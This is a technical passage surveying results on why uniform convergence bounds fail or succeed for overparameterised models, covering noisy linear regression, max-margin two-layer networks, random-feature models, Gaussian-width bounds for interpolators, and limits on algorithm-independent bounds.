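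Linear regression with more coordinates than examples is a less artificial case. Training picks the smallest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly. If the label noise has variance σ², the population loss can approach σ², the lowest possible, although the training loss is zero. Training would have produced different weights if the noise in every label had the opposite sign. The predictions of those weights differ from each actual label in S by twice its noise, so their loss on S is about 4σ², while their population loss is again near σ². A two-sided uniform bound must cover this 3σ² difference. Negrea and colleagues prove that no such bound can settle at or below 1.5σ², even after discarding up to a third of the samples.

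Their surrogate is the smallest weight vector that fits the noiseless labels. Its training loss is the average squared noise, about σ², and a uniform bound on the gap between its training and population losses goes to zero. A separate calculation shows that fitting the noise adds little to the population loss when the inputs vary weakly in very many directions. The three parts then add up to σ², the true population loss.

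When there is no label noise to remove, Negrea and colleagues suggest discarding some information about the training inputs. In their example, each input is a string of d random bits, and the label says whether ones are in the majority. (A tie-breaking rule gives opposite strings opposite labels.) The learned classifier is right everywhere except on the exact opposites of its training inputs. With d = 100 and n = 10,000 training inputs, its error rate is below 10^(−26), but those opposites form a typical sample, and it gets all of them wrong.

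The surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input before each prediction. An opposite string then causes an error only if the new bits match, which has probability about 2^(−k). For these values of d and n, the resulting bound on the original classifier's gap is about 0.14 when k = 20 and 0.00013 when k = 30, so redrawing less than a third of each input is enough to make the bound small.

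Applying this to trained networks requires a suitable surrogate, and the decomposition does not provide one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that wide trained networks combine a simple part, which determines most predictions, with a sample-specific part that adds tiny fluctuations to the decision boundary. Bachmann and colleagues tested a natural way to separate the two parts on the spheres, keeping only the best eigenfunctions of the kernel. With a small output bias, the remaining predictor still misclassified S′.

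### When a large margin is not large enough

One-sided bounds can also fail in the linear example. Suppose the signal weights of the trained classifier are reversed and its noise weights are kept. Its margins on the training sample are then about −4 + 32 = 28, so it still makes no training errors. On new data its margin is about −4, so it misclassifies nearly every point, and the gap L(f) − L_S(f) is close to 1.

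Training on this source would not produce such a classifier, but training on a source with u replaced by −u would. Someone who designs a bound without knowing the direction of u therefore has to cover the classifiers produced by both sources. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of requirement to prove that one-sided uniform bounds fail in a closely related linear problem and for a two-layer network.

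The two classifiers have the same norm, and their margins are 36 and 28. A standard margin bound is proportional to the norm divided by the margin, so its values differ by a factor of only 1.29. The bound must be nearly 1 for the bad classifier, so it is at least about 0.78 for the good one. A better proof cannot avoid this without changing the form of the bound.

Glasgow and colleagues build on the fact that the good classifier has almost the largest margin possible for its norm. In their two-layer problem, the data form four clusters. Those centred at ±μ₁ have one label and those centred at ±μ₂ have the other, so no linear classifier can separate them. Every input also has noise in all the remaining directions. The output weights are fixed, and the activation is max(0, t)^h with 1 ≤ h < 2, which includes the ReLU (h = 1).

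The results depend on two thresholds for the signal-to-noise ratio. Above the lower threshold, every network whose margin is close enough to the maximum has almost no test error. Uniform convergence fails below the higher threshold, so between the two, uniform bounds cannot explain why these networks generalise. In the same range, some networks with half the maximum margin fail completely on test data. The results also require the input dimension to be at least a constant multiple of the sample size n.

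Glasgow and colleagues prove generalisation for a two-layer network outside lazy training, in a case where uniform convergence provably fails. The proof applies to gradient descent only when training gets close to the maximum margin. They cite earlier results that training without regularisation converges towards a maximum-margin solution, or at least towards a point where small changes no longer improve the margin.

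### Exact results for a frozen first layer

The constructed cases show that uniform bounds can fail, but not how large the failure is in a more natural model. *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates its size for random-feature models, which are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so training fits only the output weights v. The inputs are uniform on a sphere, the labels are a linear function plus noise of variance τ², and the loss is squared error.

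They compare three quantities as n, m and d go to infinity together:

- the true population loss of the interpolating network with the smallest ‖v‖,
- the largest gap L(f) − L_S(f) over all networks in a norm ball slightly larger than needed to contain it,
- the largest population loss over only those networks in the ball that fit every training label.

Yang and colleagues credit the last idea to Zhou and colleagues. It excludes the functions that make two-sided bounds fail, because those functions misclassify S and so do not interpolate it.

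The table below shows how the quantities depend on the ratio n/d when the width is taken to infinity last. In the noisy case, it gives the amount by which each loss or bound exceeds τ².

| Quantity | No label noise | Label noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm needed to interpolate | constant | n/d |
| Bound over the whole norm ball | (n/d)^(−1/2) | (n/d)^(1/2) |
| Bound over interpolating networks | (n/d)^(−1) | constant |
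| True population loss | (n/d)^(−2) | (n/d)^(−1) |

Without noise, 100 times as much data reduces the classical bound by a factor of 10, the interpolating bound by a factor of 100 and the true loss by a factor of 10,000. Both bounds go to zero, but more slowly than the true loss. With noise, the same increase in data raises the classical bound by a factor of 10, while the true excess loss falls by a factor of 100. The interpolating bound stays finite but never reaches τ².

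Growth in the norm again accounts for the classical bound's failure, because the bound scales as the squared norm divided by √(n/d).

For a fixed amount of data, the bounds and the true loss both approach their infinite-width values at the same rate, 1/m, where m is the width. A bound can therefore scale correctly with width but incorrectly with sample size in the same model, as the bounds computed on MNIST did.

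Yang and colleagues got these exponents by fitting straight lines to numerical values of their exact formulas. Their proof of the formulas assumes two properties of random matrices that they do not prove. The formulas agreed with simulations with 500 hidden units, 300 examples and 200 input dimensions, but the simulations used the ReLU, which is not smooth enough for the theorem.

A frozen first layer also leaves out much of what training does. Wang and Lin (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Theory for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, show that overparameterised random-feature models need far more data in high dimensions than networks that train both layers with a form of weight decay. For the latter they prove an error of at most order

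m^(−(d+3)/d) + min(md ln n/n, √(d ln n/n)),

for target functions of limited complexity. Once the second part of the minimum applies, extra width no longer raises the limit. The result concerns the exact minimum of the regularised loss, which gradient descent may not reach.

### A Gaussian bound that gives the right answer

For one class of problems, a uniform bound matches the true loss of an interpolating predictor without an extra factor. In *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021), Koehler, Zhou and colleagues consider linear regression with at least as many coordinates as examples. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance matrix C, and the labels are w*·x plus independent noise of variance σ².

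Their measure of complexity is the Gaussian width. For a class of weight vectors 𝒦, it is

W = E sup over w in 𝒦 of |w·C^(1/2)h|,

where h is a vector of d independent standard Gaussians. This is Gaussian complexity on a different scale. For fixed noise values g_i, the sum Σ g_i x_i has the same distribution as ‖g‖C^(1/2)h, and ‖g‖ is about √n. The Gaussian complexity of the linear class, averaged over samples, is therefore about W/√n for a class closed under negation.

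The theorem says that, apart from smaller terms, every w in 𝒦 with zero training loss satisfies

L(w) ≤ W²/n ≈ G_n(F)².

The leading constant is 1. The usual proof by symmetrisation and contraction would multiply the complexity by constants, so it could not give a result this precise.

**Why it holds.** Write v = C^(1/2)(w − w*), so that L(w) = σ² + ‖v‖². Interpolation means that Zv = ξ, where Z is an n-by-d matrix of standard Gaussians and ξ is the label noise. Gordon's min-max theorem, a relative of Slepian's lemma, lets Koehler and colleagues replace the matrix Z with two Gaussian vectors, a in n dimensions and h in d dimensions. The n equations become a single condition,

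‖ ‖v‖a − ξ ‖ ≤ h·v.

Squaring the left side gives about n(‖v‖² + σ²), which is nL(w). So L(w) is at most about (h·v)²/n. Taking the supremum over the class replaces h·v with the Gaussian width plus a small term for w*.

For all weight vectors of length at most B, the bound is B² Tr(C)/n, where Tr(C) is the expected squared length of an input. This bound closely matches the true loss when the labels are pure noise. Suppose w* = 0, the noise has variance σ², and each of the d input coordinates has variance 1/d, so that Tr(C) = 1. The smallest interpolating weight vector then has squared length close to nσ²/(1 − n/d), which makes the bound close to σ²/(1 − n/d). The true loss, σ² + ‖w‖²/d, is close to the same value. With twice as many coordinates as examples, both are about 2σ².

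With a signal, the best case has a few strong directions that carry it and very many weak ones that absorb the noise. Koehler and colleagues handle the strong directions separately and write C₂ for the covariance of the rest. The loss of the smallest interpolating weight vector is then at most about

(σ + ‖w*‖√(Tr(C₂)/n))².

For σ = 0.5, ‖w*‖ = 1, Tr(C₂) = 10 and n = 10,000, this is 0.283, while the lowest possible loss is 0.25. As n grows with Tr(C₂) fixed, it approaches 0.25, provided the weak directions remain far more numerous than the examples. The bound gives the right limit even though the norm grows with the sample size.

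This is possible because the bound covers only predictors that fit the actual sample, and the norm limit B has to be close to the smallest norm that allows such a fit. If B is 20% above the minimum, the bound rises by 44%. In the linear example, the reversed classifier would need a norm only 29% larger than the good one to reach the same margin, so the limit must be tight enough to exclude it. The interpolating bound of Yang and colleagues uses a norm ball that exceeds the minimum by a constant factor, and Koehler and colleagues expect this to keep the bound above the noise level.

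The theorem also assumes Gaussian inputs, squared error and a linear model, though the noise need not be exactly Gaussian. The proof gives a value of 66 for a constant in the error terms. With that value and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only when there are at least about 13,000 examples. Koehler and colleagues believe that a similar bound holds for other input distributions, but do not prove it.

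### From linear regression towards two layers

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2022) later removed the restriction to squared error, covering other losses that depend on w·x. It bounds the population value of a smoothed loss, the Moreau envelope, by the training loss plus a complexity term. For squared error and the squared hinge loss, smoothing only rescales the loss, so the bound again applies to the population loss itself.

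*Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) also drops the requirement of exact interpolation. If the square root of the loss has Lipschitz constant K in w·x, its bound has the form

L ≤ (1 + ε)(√L_S + KW/√n)²,

where ε is small and W stands for the complexity of the weights. With squared error and zero training loss, this reduces to W²/n.

The loss in this theorem may contain additional trained parameters, so the theorem covers two-layer networks whose hidden units all use the same direction w, each with its own scale s_j and bias b_j. Such a network has the form Σ_j v_j φ(s_j w·x − b_j). For squared error, the square root of the loss then has Lipschitz constant at most Σ_j |v_j s_j|. This sum times ‖w‖ is the path norm, so for Gaussian inputs the complexity term is the path norm times √(Tr(C)/n), with no factor of 2.

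Each unit in an ordinary two-layer network has its own direction, so the network's output is not a function of a single projection w·x. Koehler and colleagues described the extension to more complex models, such as deep neural networks, as a remaining challenge. The single-projection results in these two papers do not resolve this challenge.

### Bounds that ignore the algorithm or the data

All the successful bounds in these examples use information about the data source. Gastpar and colleagues proved that bounds computed only from the training sample and the learned function cannot be uniformly tight in the overparameterised setting.

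A small example shows the reason. It has 2n inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and n training examples drawn from them at random with replacement. In one scenario, the true labels are coin flips, and the algorithm memorises the training labels but guesses the rest. About 61% of the inputs are not in the sample, and the algorithm gets half of these wrong, so its error rate is about 0.30. In the other, the algorithm happens to output the true labelling every time, so its error rate is zero.

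In both scenarios, the learned function is a random labelling that agrees with the sample. The joint distribution of the sample and the function is the same in both, so nothing computed from them can distinguish an error rate of 0.30 from one of zero. Any estimate of the error rate is therefore off by at least 0.15 on average in one of the two scenarios. A valid upper bound must hold for the memorising algorithm, so it is loose for the other one.

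A held-out test set avoids the problem because the learned function does not depend on it. Designing the bound for a known algorithm also rules out this particular example. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that a trade-off remains. When the model is overparameterised, if an algorithm learns well on certain collections of data sources, no bound can be tight for it on every source. An algorithm that always outputs the same function learns nothing, but its error rate is easy to estimate.

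Koehler and colleagues discuss a related result by Bartlett and Long for linear regression, which rules out tight bounds on the excess risk that depend only on the learned predictor and the sample size. Koehler and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result because it also uses the training loss being zero, and because it bounds the generalisation gap instead of the excess risk over the unknown noise level.
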